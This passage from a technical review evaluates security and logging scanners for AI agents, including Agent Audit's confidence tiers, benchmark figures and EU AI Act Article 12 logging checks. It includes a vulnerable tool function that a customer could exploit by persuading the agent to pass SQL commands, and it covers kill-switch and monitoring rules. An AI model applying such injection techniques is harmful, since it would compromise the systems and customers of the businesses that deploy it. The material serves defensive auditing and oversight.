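The scanners run in parallel and send their raw results to a rule engine. The engine maps 73 kinds of pattern to 57 rules, sorts the findings by confidence and merges duplicates. For example, if a general prompt injection rule and a LangChain rule match the same line, the engine reports one finding. Drako, by contrast, can deduct points twice for one missing log.

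### From base confidence to tier

Suppose the shop gives its refund agent a third tool:

```python
@tool("find_orders")
def find_orders(email: str) -> list:
    """Return a customer's orders."""
    cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'")
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The function inserts the email address directly into a database query. A customer could persuade the model to supply an "address" that contains database commands, which is an SQL injection. Agent Audit would handle this code as follows:

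1. PythonScanner recognises the `@tool` line, one of 12 patterns that mark a function as a tool. Findings inside a tool start with a confidence of 0.90, and findings in other functions start with 0.55.
2. It marks the parameter `email` as untrusted and builds a graph of where the value goes.
3. It looks for code that makes the value safe, such as a query that passes the address separately from the command. If it finds any, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20.
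4. It searches the graph and finds that `email` reaches `cursor.execute`, a function on its list of dangerous operations.
5. The rule engine files the result under AGENT-041, the rule for SQL injection, and assigns a tier.

A confidence of at least 0.92 puts a finding in the BLOCK tier, 0.60 in WARN and 0.30 in INFO. Agent Audit suppresses anything lower as a likely false alarm. Without further adjustments, the same query gives four results:

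| Where the query is | Input sanitised? | Confidence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a tool | no | 0.90 | WARN |
| In a tool | yes | 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 | suppressed |
| In another function | no | 0.55 | INFO |
| In another function | yes | 0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11 | suppressed |

Neither starting value reaches BLOCK. To get there, a finding needs a boost from one of the scanner's more than 20 other adjustments, some of which lower the confidence, for instance in test files. However, the sample report in the README from Zhang and colleagues shows an SQL injection much like this one under BLOCK and gives that tier's threshold as 90%. If that version used 0.90, the unadjusted finding in `find_orders` would be BLOCK there and WARN under the published threshold.

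The multiplier for sanitised input can hide real flaws. The calls that trigger it include `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type. `isinstance(email, str)` confirms only that the address is text, so an SQL injection would also pass. If the scanner applies the multiplier whatever type the call checks for, that line lowers the confidence to 0.18 and the finding disappears.

Moving code can also change the tier, because the analysis stops at the end of each function. If the developer puts the query in a helper function that `find_orders` calls, Agent Audit can't follow the address into the helper. It may still report the helper, whose own parameter counts as untrusted, but the confidence would start at 0.55. The finding would drop from WARN to INFO, although customers could still attack the shop in the same way.

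Zhang and colleagues justify the higher starting value by the elevated risk when tools process model-generated input. That mixes some severity into a number meant to measure confidence. The higher value also has a basis in confidence, since a tool's arguments come from the model, while an ordinary function may receive only trusted values. But the paper doesn't report how often findings in each tier were correct, and Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds empirically rather than deriving them from a formal model.

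### Severity decides whether a build fails

Despite its name, the BLOCK tier doesn't block a release. Zhang and colleagues also give each rule one of five severity levels: info, low, medium, high or critical. `--severity high` hides findings below high, while `--fail-on high` makes the command return an error code if any finding is high or above, which stops an automated build. By default, the ready-made GitHub workflow reports findings from low upwards and fails at high. That is stricter than Drako's default, which fails only on critical findings, and more lenient than Trustabl's, which fails on medium findings and above.

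AGENT-041 has critical severity, so according to the documentation, the SQL query would fail the build whether it is in the helper function or the tool, even though the finding in the helper function is only INFO. AGENT-032, which reports an MCP server without a sandbox, has medium severity and would not fail a build at the default setting, even with a confidence of 0.99. A team that wants to stop releases only for near-certain findings would need its own script to read the tiers from the results.

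Agent Audit reports its results as terminal text, JSON, Markdown or SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), a standard JSON layout for findings from code scanners. GitHub and the VS Code editor can read SARIF, so developers see each finding beside the line it concerns. This works well for the SQL query, which is on one line. A missing log has no line of its own, so the scanner has to attach the finding to another one, such as the start of the tool or the place where the program creates the agent.

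### The rules on kill switches and monitoring

Agent Audit has three rules under ASI10, OWASP's category for rogue agents. The project's home page, agent-audit's *Security linting for AI agents*, summarises them as "no kill switch, no monitoring". It lists AGENT-024 with two other rules on missing guardrails. Those two cover iteration limits and human approval, so AGENT-024 must be the rule for kill switches, which are ways to stop a running agent. The page gives no trigger pattern or severity for AGENT-024 and no identifier for the monitoring rule.

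The table of rules that Zhang and colleagues publish with version 0.18.2 covers 21 of that version's 53 rules, and neither of these is among them. The closest entries are all absence rules with high severity:

| Rule | What is missing |
|---|---|
| AGENT-022 | error handling in a tool |
| AGENT-028 | an iteration limit |
| AGENT-037 | human approval |
| AGENT-050 | safety settings on LangChain's `AgentExecutor` |

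The rules on kill switches and monitoring may well be rated high too, which would make them fail a build by default, but this is a guess based on the neighbouring rules.

Zhang and colleagues scanned nine targets and list the OWASP categories in which each had findings. Only CrewAI and Google's agent framework had any under ASI10. Two deliberately vulnerable agent projects had none. An agent built to be insecure for training purposes is unlikely to include a kill switch and behaviour monitoring, so their absence alone probably doesn't trigger a finding. The scanner is open source, so a developer can check the conditions in the code.

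A finding about monitoring, even a correct one, doesn't show whether the agent keeps an audit trail. A monitor could raise an alarm when the refund agent pays out more than 1,000 dollars in an hour but save nothing about the individual refunds. The shop would then pass a check for monitoring and still be unable to settle the dispute over order A17. If the shop instead kept a complete log that nobody read, it would have an audit trail but no monitoring.

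The original refund agent would probably get a finding for its missing iteration limit, and perhaps others for human approval and error handling. The error-handling rule, AGENT-022, comes closest to checking for logging, because an error handler is an obvious place to record errors. But judging by its title, the rule would also accept a handler that returns "refund failed" to the model and records nothing.

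### 42 known vulnerabilities

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, Agent-Vuln-Bench, from 22 samples with 42 vulnerabilities that experts had marked. Some samples reproduce published flaws, such as a LangChain component that ran a model's output as code. Others copy patterns from agents in production or attacks on MCP configurations. A finding counts as correct if it names the right file and line.

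They compared Agent Audit with two general scanners, Bandit, which checks Python, and Semgrep, which handles more than 30 languages. The conference version by Zhang and colleagues gives recall for each of the benchmark's three sets, which converts into these counts:

| Set | Vulnerabilities | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection and remote code execution | 19 | 19 | 9 | 11 |
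| MCP configuration and components | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Data and authentication | 14 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| **All** | 42 | 40 | 10 | 11 |

Agent Audit has a recall of 40/42, or 95%. It missed a password in a Markdown file and a background process that its rules did not yet cover. It also raised 6 false alarms, all from its MCP configuration checks, so its precision is 40/46, or 87%. The other two scanners raised no false alarms.

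The paper reports a recall of 29.7% for Bandit, with 11 vulnerabilities found and 26 missed. That recall is correct for a total of 37, but the benchmark has 42 vulnerabilities, which would make it 26.2%. The number 37 most likely comes from an earlier benchmark with 19 samples, for which agent-audit lists recalls of 94.6%, 27.0% and 29.7% (35, 10 and 11 out of 37). The rows for Agent Audit and Semgrep, but not Bandit's, seem to have been updated when samples were added.

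The counts of exclusive detections don't fit either. The paper reports that Agent Audit alone found 30 vulnerabilities and Bandit alone found one. But all 11 of Bandit's detections are in the injection set, where Agent Audit found every vulnerability, so Bandit can't have found one alone. Agent Audit also found the one vulnerability that Semgrep detected in the third set, so it shares at least 12 of its 40 detections with another scanner and found at most 28 alone.

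None of these slips changes the ranking, and the corrected recall makes Bandit look worse. The choice of samples matters more, because the headline figure of four times Semgrep's recall includes MCP files, which the two general scanners don't interpret. In the injection set, where all three scan Python code, Agent Audit found 19, Bandit 11 and Semgrep 9, which is still a clear lead but closer to two to one. The same people wrote the scanner and chose the samples, and they don't mention setting any samples aside while writing the rules.

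### No sample for a missing log

None of the three sets is about records of what an agent did, and the paper describes no sample that lacks a log. The results table lists Agent Audit as covering all ten OWASP categories, but that doesn't mean the benchmark tested the monitoring rule. The described sample that best fits the rogue agents category modifies itself by loading new code.

The 95% recall therefore applies to flaws such as the query in `find_orders`, not to missing monitoring. Absence rules are harder to get right and could have much lower recall.

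The scoring method would also need to change. If the expert marked a missing log at the line that defines `issue_refund` and the scanner reported it at the line that creates the agent, a comparison by line number would count one missed vulnerability and one false alarm, even though both had found the same problem. A benchmark for logging could match findings by tool or by agent instead. ReDit, which checks logging in agent code against the EU AI Act, does have a benchmark for logging.

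Zhang and colleagues use a simpler test in their live demonstration, where they add or remove a single vulnerability and compare the scanner's output. The same test would work well for logs. The shop could scan the refund agent with complete logging, delete the two lines that record refunds, and scan again. A useful rule would report only the second version. Repeating the test with the logging in a callback, a wrapper or another module would show which of these locations the rule detects.

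### 18,899 skills on ClawHub

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran Agent Audit on 18,899 skills from ClawHub, a public collection of skills for the personal AI agent OpenClaw. The scan produced 13,947 findings, including 1,996 in the BLOCK tier. Seven rules they had added for OpenClaw produced 1,845 of the findings, and 1,034 of those came from AGENT-058, a rule for disguised shell commands. Agent Audit flagged 46.6% of the skills that contain scripts and 16.8% of those that don't.

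These figures count what the scanner reported, not confirmed flaws. In another copy of the project page, Zhang and colleagues call the same 13,947 findings "vulnerabilities", which would be true only if every finding were correct. According to the README, the developers validated the scanner on these skills "at 80% precision". If that figure is right, about 2,800 of the findings are false alarms.

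The README gives no basis for the 80%. It doesn't state how many findings were checked, how they were chosen or who checked them. The figure could cover all findings or only the BLOCK tier, or it could be the share of flagged skills that had at least one real problem, and these could differ widely. Checking a random sample of 400 of the 13,947 findings by hand would be enough to estimate a precision of 80% to within about 4 percentage points. Without such details, the number is weaker evidence than the benchmark's 87%, for which the paper at least gives the counts.

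The tiers matter more on ClawHub than in a build because users there have to decide whether to install a skill. According to Heady's *Agent Audit Scanner*, the agent should tell its user not to enable a skill with a BLOCK finding, leave the decision to the user for WARN, and mention INFO findings briefly. The one exception to the thresholds is that a skill that modifies certain files, such as the one that holds the agent's memory, is rated BLOCK whatever the confidence. In that case the tier reflects severity, or how much damage is possible.

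If there are no findings, Heady's instructions are to confirm that the skill is safe to enable. A lack of findings doesn't justify that conclusion even for the flaws Agent Audit looks for, since Agent Audit missed 2 of 42 on its own benchmark. A skill that issues refunds without recording them might produce no findings.

### Rules against models

The scanners compared so far all use fixed rules. Language models can also look for flaws in code, and two studies from 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions about how well that works.

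Pellew and Raza (2026), in *RealVuln*, tested 15 scanners on 26 Python projects that their developers had made vulnerable on purpose, mostly for teaching. They labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand and added 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Their main measure, F₃, combines precision P and recall R:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

The formula, which they scale to 100, gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The more common F₁ weights them equally. These are the results for all three rule-based scanners, both specialised security products and the best general model:

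| Scanner | Method | Recall | Precision | F₁ | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | security product with a model | 80.9% | 38.8% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general model | 49.8% | 78.5% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Semgrep | rules | 17.5% | 20.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | rules | 16.7% | 28.2% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | security agent with a model | 7.7% | 60.5% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
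| SonarQube | rules | 6.5% | 61.1% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

The researchers who ran the study own Kolega.Dev, as they disclose. It ranks first under F₃, which they chose as the main measure, and sixth under F₁, behind five general models. Their table contradicts their claim that specialised scanners rank above general models under every measure. The SecLab agent, which is also specialised, scores below every general model because it examines only three to five kinds of threat in each project. All ten general models scored higher than all three rule-based scanners, and this result is better supported. It holds under F₁ as well as F₃, so it doesn't depend on the extra weight F₃ gives to recall. Stronger models have appeared since the test, so the gap has probably grown.

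Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, found the reverse. They used three small open models on a laptop to check three established Python programs, and compared the results with Bandit's findings of medium or high severity. No model reproduced more than a quarter of these in any program. In Fail2ban, which blocks repeated login attempts, Bandit had 37 such findings and the best model matched about one. Between 14% and 89% of the models' findings were false alarms, depending on the model and the program. For example, the models flagged licence texts as errors and the constant `calendar.MONDAY` as a password.

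Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as correct. Pellew and Raza used labels people made by reading the code. Yohn and colleagues used Bandit's own output, so Bandit got a perfect score by definition and a model could at best match it. A model gained no recall for finding a real flaw that Bandit had missed, and lost recall for rightly ignoring one of Bandit's false alarms. The effect could be large, because Bandit found only 11 of the 42 vulnerabilities in Agent-Vuln-Bench. Bandit's output also gave few findings to compare against, with 4 relevant ones in one program and none in another, Yum. Calculating recall for Yum would mean dividing by zero, and Yohn and colleagues recorded it as 0.

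The definition can't explain everything, though, because the models' false alarms were plainly wrong whatever Bandit reported. The models were also much weaker than those in RealVuln. Yohn and colleagues gave their models one file at a time with a fixed instruction, while the RealVuln models could search the whole project, open other files and revise their conclusions. The RealVuln projects also averaged 26 vulnerabilities each, so a scanner that flagged code readily was often right, whereas mature programs offer far more chances for a false alarm. The two studies are compatible, because a strong model with access to the whole project can beat fixed rules even if a small model that sees isolated files can be nearly useless.

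A scanner's precision can differ widely between benchmarks. Semgrep's was 100% on Agent-Vuln-Bench and 20.5% on RealVuln, where any finding that matched no label counted as a false alarm. Agent Audit's 87% could change as much on different code.

Rules are still faster in practice. Agent Audit checked 22,009 lines in 0.87 seconds, whereas the laptop models took between one and four hours per program. In RealVuln, the general models cost between 8 and 136 dollars per 100,000 lines, and none returned results for all 26 projects. A team could reasonably run rules on every change and a model before each release.

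Neither study tested for missing logs. Pellew and Raza cover flaws such as injection and faulty authentication but leave out configuration, and Yohn and colleagues have no logging category for Bandit's findings. A strong model may still do better than rules here, because the models' lead in RealVuln was especially large for flaws that require an understanding of what the code does, and finding a missing log requires a similar understanding. For SQL injection, the models' recall was 95% against 32%. A model that can search the refund project could open the image resizer, find that its logger is unrelated to refunds, and identify a function called `record_event` as logging if it writes to a file. It still couldn't determine from the code whether the production server sets `CREWAI_TRACING_ENABLED`.

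## ReDit's check of every logging point against the EU AI Act

ReDit is a scanner built only to find missing log entries in agents. It checks whether each event in an agent's workflow has a log entry at the right point, as Rodoshi (2026) describes in *An Automated Compliance Checker for AI Agent Logging and Record-Keeping*, a master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington. ReDit's rules are an interpretation of the record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act of 2024. Those duties are less detailed than many scanner makers suggest.

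### What Articles 12, 19 and 26 require

The three articles apply only to high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
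- monitoring the system after it reaches the market
- monitoring its operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses it

Articles 19 and 26 set the retention period. Providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. Deployers have the same minimum and must also monitor the system and report serious incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws can change the period, especially those on personal data. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* says the provider may be the company that built the agent and launched it under its own brand, while a company that uses the agent is normally a deployer. A shop that writes and runs its own agent could be both.

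Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* gives examples such as scoring credit applications, filtering résumés and triaging emergency calls. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. The shop's refund agent fits neither list, so the three articles probably don't apply to it. They probably would if the shop also let the agent score customers who apply to pay in instalments. The Act makes an exception for systems that don't materially influence decisions, but an agent that approves applications by itself could hardly rely on it.

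Article 12 lists specific log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, such as by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the Act prescribes no fields or format. It doesn't mention tool calls or specify where in the code logging should happen. Kainan and Hershman also find no requirement for an agent session log. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) read the Act as prescribing outcomes such as traceability rather than particular architectures.

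Some vendors read much more into the text. Shotwell, who makes the AIR Blackbox scanner, says Article 12 "actually requires" cryptographic chaining of log entries. A marketing post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, in *An open-source scanner just tested AI agent code*, lists the arguments and response of every external call as a legal requirement. Both would improve an audit trail, but neither is in Article 12. Help Net Security's contributor, who is developing a tool for signing agent logs, concedes that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs but argues that a log anyone can silently edit is worthless as evidence. That is a good reason to protect the log, but a scanner that reports an unprotected log as a breach of Article 12 goes further than the law.

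A scanner's maker therefore has to choose among reasonable interpretations. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the logs of a high-risk system should also show how people and the AI share the work, including handovers of authority, checks by human overseers and who made the final decision. If the instalment agent passed a doubtful application to a clerk, this reading would require a record of the handover and of the clerk's decision, so logging every tool call might not be enough.

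### When the duties start to apply

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its main stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In April 2026, Help Net Security listed two draft standards relevant to logging, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC DIS 24970.

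The duties will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the shop launches its instalment agent in 2027 and doesn't change the design, the agent could run without Article 12 logs even after December. Redesigning it later to approve loans without a clerk would probably count as a significant change.

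Many pages about scanners still give the old date. *The 6 Technical Checks Your AI Agents Need Before August 2026* has it in the title. Help Net Security's article gives it too, though the date was correct when the article appeared because the postponement was still under negotiation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) recommends that makers of these checkers keep a versioned store of legal rules, each linked to its source. It also advises users to treat the checkers as a starting point, because none of them gives a complete assessment.

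### From the law to a rule

Rodoshi breaks Article 12 into ten requirements and writes them as rules in a domain-specific language, which is a language designed for one task. This keeps the legal interpretation separate from the code analyser, so if the law changes, only the rules should need editing.

ReDit applies the rules in three steps:

1. It builds a control-flow graph from the agent's source code. Each node in the graph is a step in the program, and each arrow leads to a step that can come next. An `if` statement has two arrows leading out of it.
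2. It builds a data-flow graph, which shows where each value comes from and where the program uses it.
3. It checks whether each event covered by the rules has a log entry at the correct location.

Rodoshi names four kinds of event: tool calls, model calls, validation steps and session boundaries. Applied to the refund agent, they differ in how much of the evidence is in the shop's own code:

| Event | In the refund agent | Where the code is |
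|---|---|---|
| Tool call | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund` | functions in the project, which CrewAI calls |
| Model call | each request to the language model | inside CrewAI |
| Validation step | none in the original version | the project, if the developer adds one |
| Session boundary | the start and end of a run | the code that starts the crew |

Model calls are the hardest for a static scanner to check because the shop's code never calls the model directly. The scanner has to know how CrewAI works or analyse CrewAI's code too. A rule that every validation step must be logged has a different problem, which is that an agent with no validation, such as the original refund agent, passes it. If a developer then adds a limit on refunds but forgets to log it, the scanner reports a new finding even though the agent is now safer.

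ReDit's check is far stricter than Drako's Article 12 rule, which accepts one logging name in any Python file. The image resizer's logger would not help the refund agent pass, because no code path for a refund reaches it.

### A path check on the refund tool

The following example uses an illustrative rule of the same type, not one of Rodoshi's ten. After a tool attempts a payment, every path to the end of the function must contain a log entry with the outcome. Suppose the developer has added a limit of 100 dollars, some error handling and two log entries:

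```python
@tool("issue_refund")
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str:
    """Refund a customer."""
    log.info("refund requested: %s %s", order_id, amount)
    if amount > 100:
        return "needs approval"
    try:
        result = payments.refund(order_id, amount)
    except payments.Declined:
        return "refund declined"
    log.info("refund result: %s", result)
    return result
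```

A scanner that searches the function for logging calls finds two and passes it. The control-flow graph has three ordinary paths, and only one of them records an outcome:

| Path | Log entries | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount over 100 dollars | request | not applicable, since there is no payment attempt |
| Payment declined | request | finding |
| Payment succeeds | request and result | pass |

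The finding matters because a customer whose refund the provider declined is more likely to complain than one who got the money. The log would include the agent's refund request but not the provider's response.

Listing every path works for a function this small but not for a large one. Twenty `if` statements in a row produce 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million, and a loop can produce infinitely many. A checker can avoid listing them by starting at the payment and following the arrows without passing through any log entry. If it reaches the end of the function this way, some path has no record of the outcome.

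```python
graph = {
    "log request": ["limit check"],
    "limit check": ["return needs approval", "payment"],
    "payment": ["log result", "return declined"],
    "log result": ["return result"],
}
logs = {"log request", "log result"}

def unlogged_exits(start):
    exits, seen, todo = [], set(), [start]
    while todo:
        node = todo.pop()
        if node in logs or node in seen:
            continue
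        seen.add(node)
        if node not in graph:
            exits.append(node)
        todo += graph.get(node, [])
    return exits

print(unlogged_exits("payment"))
```

This prints `['return declined']`. The search visits each step at most once, so it stays fast even when the function has many paths. Starting from "limit check" instead also finds "return needs approval". That would matter for a rule about validation steps, because the log never shows that the agent refused a 150-dollar refund.

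The check covers what a log entry records as well as where it is placed. If the developer replaced the second log entry with `log.info("done")`, the control-flow graph would look the same, but the data-flow graph would change because the value that `payments.refund` returns would no longer reach the log. A rule that uses both graphs can therefore reject an entry that is in the right place but records nothing useful.

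The function takes a fourth path if the payment provider doesn't answer and `payments.refund` raises a timeout error that the function doesn't catch. It then exits immediately without logging the outcome, even though the money may have moved. Almost any line of Python can raise an error, so a scanner that draws an arrow for every possible one will produce findings in nearly every function. Leaving out those arrows keeps the number of findings manageable, but the scanner then misses the timeout. A compromise would be to draw them only for calls to systems outside the program, such as payment providers and databases.

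The developer can cover all the payment paths with a `finally` block, which Python runs however the function ends:

```python
    outcome = "unknown"
    try:
        outcome = payments.refund(order_id, amount)
        return outcome
    except payments.Declined:
        outcome = "refund declined"
        return outcome
    finally:
        log.info("refund outcome: %s %s %s", order_id, amount, outcome)
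```

A timeout now leaves an entry with the outcome "unknown", so the shop knows to check with the payment provider. If the whole server crashes, there will still be no entry, and no rule about code paths can prevent that.

### The test on 70 agents

Rodoshi tested ReDit on 70 labelled agents and reports a precision of 0.9302, a recall of 0.8333 and an F₁ of 0.8791. Unlike Agent-Vuln-Bench, this benchmark is about logging, so the figures directly measure how well ReDit detects missing records. Because the two benchmarks are so different, ReDit's recall can't be compared directly with Agent Audit's 95%.

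The smallest whole numbers that fit these figures are 40 correct findings, 3 false alarms and 8 missed problems:

precision = 40 / 43 ≈ 0.9302

recall = 40 / 48 ≈ 0.8333

If the benchmark counts each agent once, as having a logging gap or not, these are the only numbers that fit. ReDit would then have correctly passed the other 19 agents. Rodoshi doesn't state the unit in the abstract, and with ten requirements per agent, the benchmark could instead contain up to 700 separate verdicts. The true counts would then be multiples of the numbers above.

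On the first reading, 48 of the 70 agents have a gap. A scanner that flagged every agent without looking at the code would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 48/70, and its F₁ would be

2 × 48 / (70 + 48) ≈ 0.81

ReDit's 0.88 is better, but by less than the number alone suggests. Its main advantage is that it correctly passes 19 of the 22 agents that have no gap, whereas the scanner that flags everything passes none. The figures are also imprecise because there are so few agents. The 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 91% for recall and about 81% to 98% for precision.

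On the same reading, ReDit passed 27 agents, and 8 of them (30%) had a logging gap. For a team that relies on a pass, these misses are the more serious errors. A scanner of this type can miss a gap because it counts a log entry that doesn't record the event, or because it doesn't recognise the event, for example when the program loads its tools from a database. The abstract doesn't break the misses down by cause.

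It also doesn't say who labelled the agents. If the person who wrote the ten rules also applied the labels, a high score shows only that the program follows that person's reading of Article 12, whether or not that reading is right. The test would be stronger if two people, one of them a lawyer, labelled the agents separately. The share of labels on which they disagreed would show how much room the article leaves for interpretation.

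The labels may also be wrong if the labellers looked only at source code, because they would mark an agent as non-compliant even if a gateway recorded all its traffic in production. ReDit would make the same mistake, and the benchmark would count its finding as correct. The 93% precision would then measure how often ReDit is right about the code, and its precision in detecting records that are actually missing could be lower.

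### 770 agents on GitHub

Rodoshi then ran ReDit on 770 open-source agents from GitHub and found no logging in 256 of them, or 33%. A simple search like Drako's could probably identify most of these. Path analysis is more useful for the other 514, which have some logging, but possibly in the wrong places.

The study's other main result is that no high-risk agent fully complies with Article 12. The strength of this evidence depends on how many agents Rodoshi classed as high-risk, which the abstract doesn't give. If there were 100, the share of all such agents that fully comply would very probably be below 3%, but with only 10 it could be as high as 26%.

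The abstract also doesn't explain how Rodoshi assigned the label, which matters just as much. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which the code may not show. A repository with a function called `score_applicant` could be a bank's lending system or a student's exercise. The project's description may help, but developers often describe the uses they hope for. A classifier that relied on words such as "credit" or "hiring" would include both the lending system and the exercise.

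"Fully complies" is also a demanding standard, because an agent must meet all ten requirements. An agent with an independent 80% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An agent that logs everything except the end of a session would fail, just like one that logs nothing. The share of agents that met each requirement would be more informative, because it would show developers which entries are usually missing.

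If the benchmark counts agents and a gap means a breach of any requirement, 22 of its 70 agents comply fully, whereas none of the high-risk agents in the larger study do. Rodoshi may have included compliant agents on purpose, which would make sense because a benchmark needs them to measure false alarms. But a scanner's precision on that mix doesn't carry over to a population in which almost every agent has a gap.

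These findings don't establish that the 770 projects break the law. The duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also explains that the Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency. Under this exemption, publishing an experimental recruitment agent on GitHub is different from using it to reject job applicants.

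Public code is probably also a poor sample of deployed agents. It includes tutorials and abandoned experiments, which have little need for an audit trail, and leaves out companies' private systems. A company that copies an open-source agent may add its own logging before using it, or connect the agent to a monitoring service without changing the code. The 33% figure therefore applies to published code. The share of deployed agents without any record could be much lower, but it can't be estimated from the study.

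### Where the 89% figure comes from

The statistic that 89% of AI agent code fails Article 12 circulates more widely than Rodoshi's results. It comes from *Open-source scanner finds 97% of AI agent code non-compliant EU AI Act*, a post published on March 4, 2026 (airblackbox, 2026). The scanner, AIR Blackbox, checked 5,754 Python files in 11 popular projects, including AutoGPT, AutoGen and LlamaIndex, and 89% of the files failed its Article 12 check. A file passed if the scanner found any one of structured logging, an audit trail, timestamps or log integrity.

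The figure is a share of files, and most files in a program don't need logging. Suppose 11 of a project's 100 files handle all its tool calls and log each one completely, while the other 89 contain data formats, tests and helper functions. AIR Blackbox would report that 89% of the files fail, even though the project's records have no gaps. A file that logs nothing might also pass if all it does is add a timestamp to a picture. AIR Blackbox warns that checking one file at a time misses logging elsewhere in the project and that the scanner doesn't assess legal compliance.

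Two posts that repeated the numbers left out those warnings. In *97% of AI Agent Code Fails EU AI Act*, t49qnsx7qt-kpanks attributes the results to "production AI agent codebases". The same account's other post takes the 97% of files that failed the risk management check and reports it as 97% of projects. That result is impossible because AIR Blackbox scanned only 11 projects, so 10 failures would be 91% and 11 would be 100%. Both posts end by advertising a paid audit.

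Shotwell's later figures are hard to reconcile with the original failure rate of 89%. In a comment about a scan of more than 200,000 files, Shotwell puts compliance with Article 12 at 94% "on the surface", mostly because of basic logging, which implies a failure rate of 6%. *The 6 Technical Checks*, by the same developer, reports that 78% of 882 code samples lack audit logging. The rates depend on the sample and on what counts as a record. None of them is a usable estimate of how many agents lack an audit trail, though Rodoshi's 256 out of 770 at least counts whole agents.

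### All paths in the code, or all records in production

Rodoshi gives two reasons for analysing code instead of running the agent. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so test runs cover only some of the paths it can take. Static analysis can also find a logging gap in time to fix it before the agent is deployed.

The first reason is strongest for rare events. Suppose the payment provider declines one refund in 200. A team that tests the agent with 50 refunds has a 78% chance (0.995⁵⁰) of never seeing a declined one, so it would probably not notice that the log entry is missing. The path check finds the gap without running the agent.

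Early checks may be more useful now that AI writes so much code. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined 4,550 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 81 open-source repositories. In 58.4% of the repositories, AI coding agents changed logging less often than people did. Only 4.7% of the pull requests came with explicit instructions about logging, and the agents ignored those instructions 67% of the time. People made 72.5% of later log repairs. The study suggests adding automatic checks to the build process, and a path check would work well for this.

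Rodoshi's claim that static analysis covers all reachable events and paths is too strong for real agents, because it holds only for code that the scanner can read and analyse. If a program chooses its tools at run time, the graph may lack the arrows that lead to them. A graph can also contain paths that never occur, such as a branch for negative refunds when an earlier check has rejected them. A missing log on such a path is a false alarm. A scanner can also overlook a logging statement and falsely report a missing record. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, the search for logging statements had a recall of 94%, and its misses probably included custom wrappers.

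The larger difficulty is that logging can happen outside the agent's code. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a governance layer outside the agent that writes an audit event for each tool call. With such a layer, the shop would have a record of refund requests even if `issue_refund` contained no logging, but ReDit would still report a gap if it scanned only the agent's source. Rodoshi treats record-keeping as a structural property of the agent's code, whereas Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow automatic logging without specifying whether a tool, a framework or a separate server writes the entries.

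How much this weakens the case for static analysis depends on who runs the agent. A company that sells the instalment agent to other shops can't count on every customer having a gateway, so the agent needs to produce its own logs. Checking every path before release is a good way to find gaps in them. A shop that runs its own agent behind its own gateway can reasonably rely on the gateway's records. When ReDit reports a finding, that shop has reason to look for the event in the gateway's log before changing any code.

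Other duties depend on what happens in a particular conversation. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is true of the EU's data protection law, because whether an agent may disclose something can depend on whether the customer gave or withdrew consent a few messages earlier. The code can show that the agent checks for consent, but not whether this customer had given it. Similarly, a path check can establish that the code is written to log a declined refund, but only the stored log shows that the entry arrived and was still there six months later. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) tests coverage against a record that the agent doesn't write. For the shop, that could be the payment provider's list of refund attempts, which would reveal a missing entry whether the cause was a gap in the code, a full disk or a server crash halfway through a refund.

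## Checking the records of running agents

An investigator who has the refund agent's stored log can check whether the entries arrived, whether they match the refunds that took place, and whether anyone has altered them. Each check needs something to compare the log with. A hash chain exposes later edits, for example, but only a second record of the refunds can show that the agent omitted an entry or wrote a false one.

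### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an agent's action. They define five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question about a refund | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent refund, and with what result? | share of actions in the record, and share of required fields for each |
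| Lifecycle coverage | What came before it, such as a blocked attempt? | share of the run's phases in the record |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the shop's rules? | share of rules that the record can decide |
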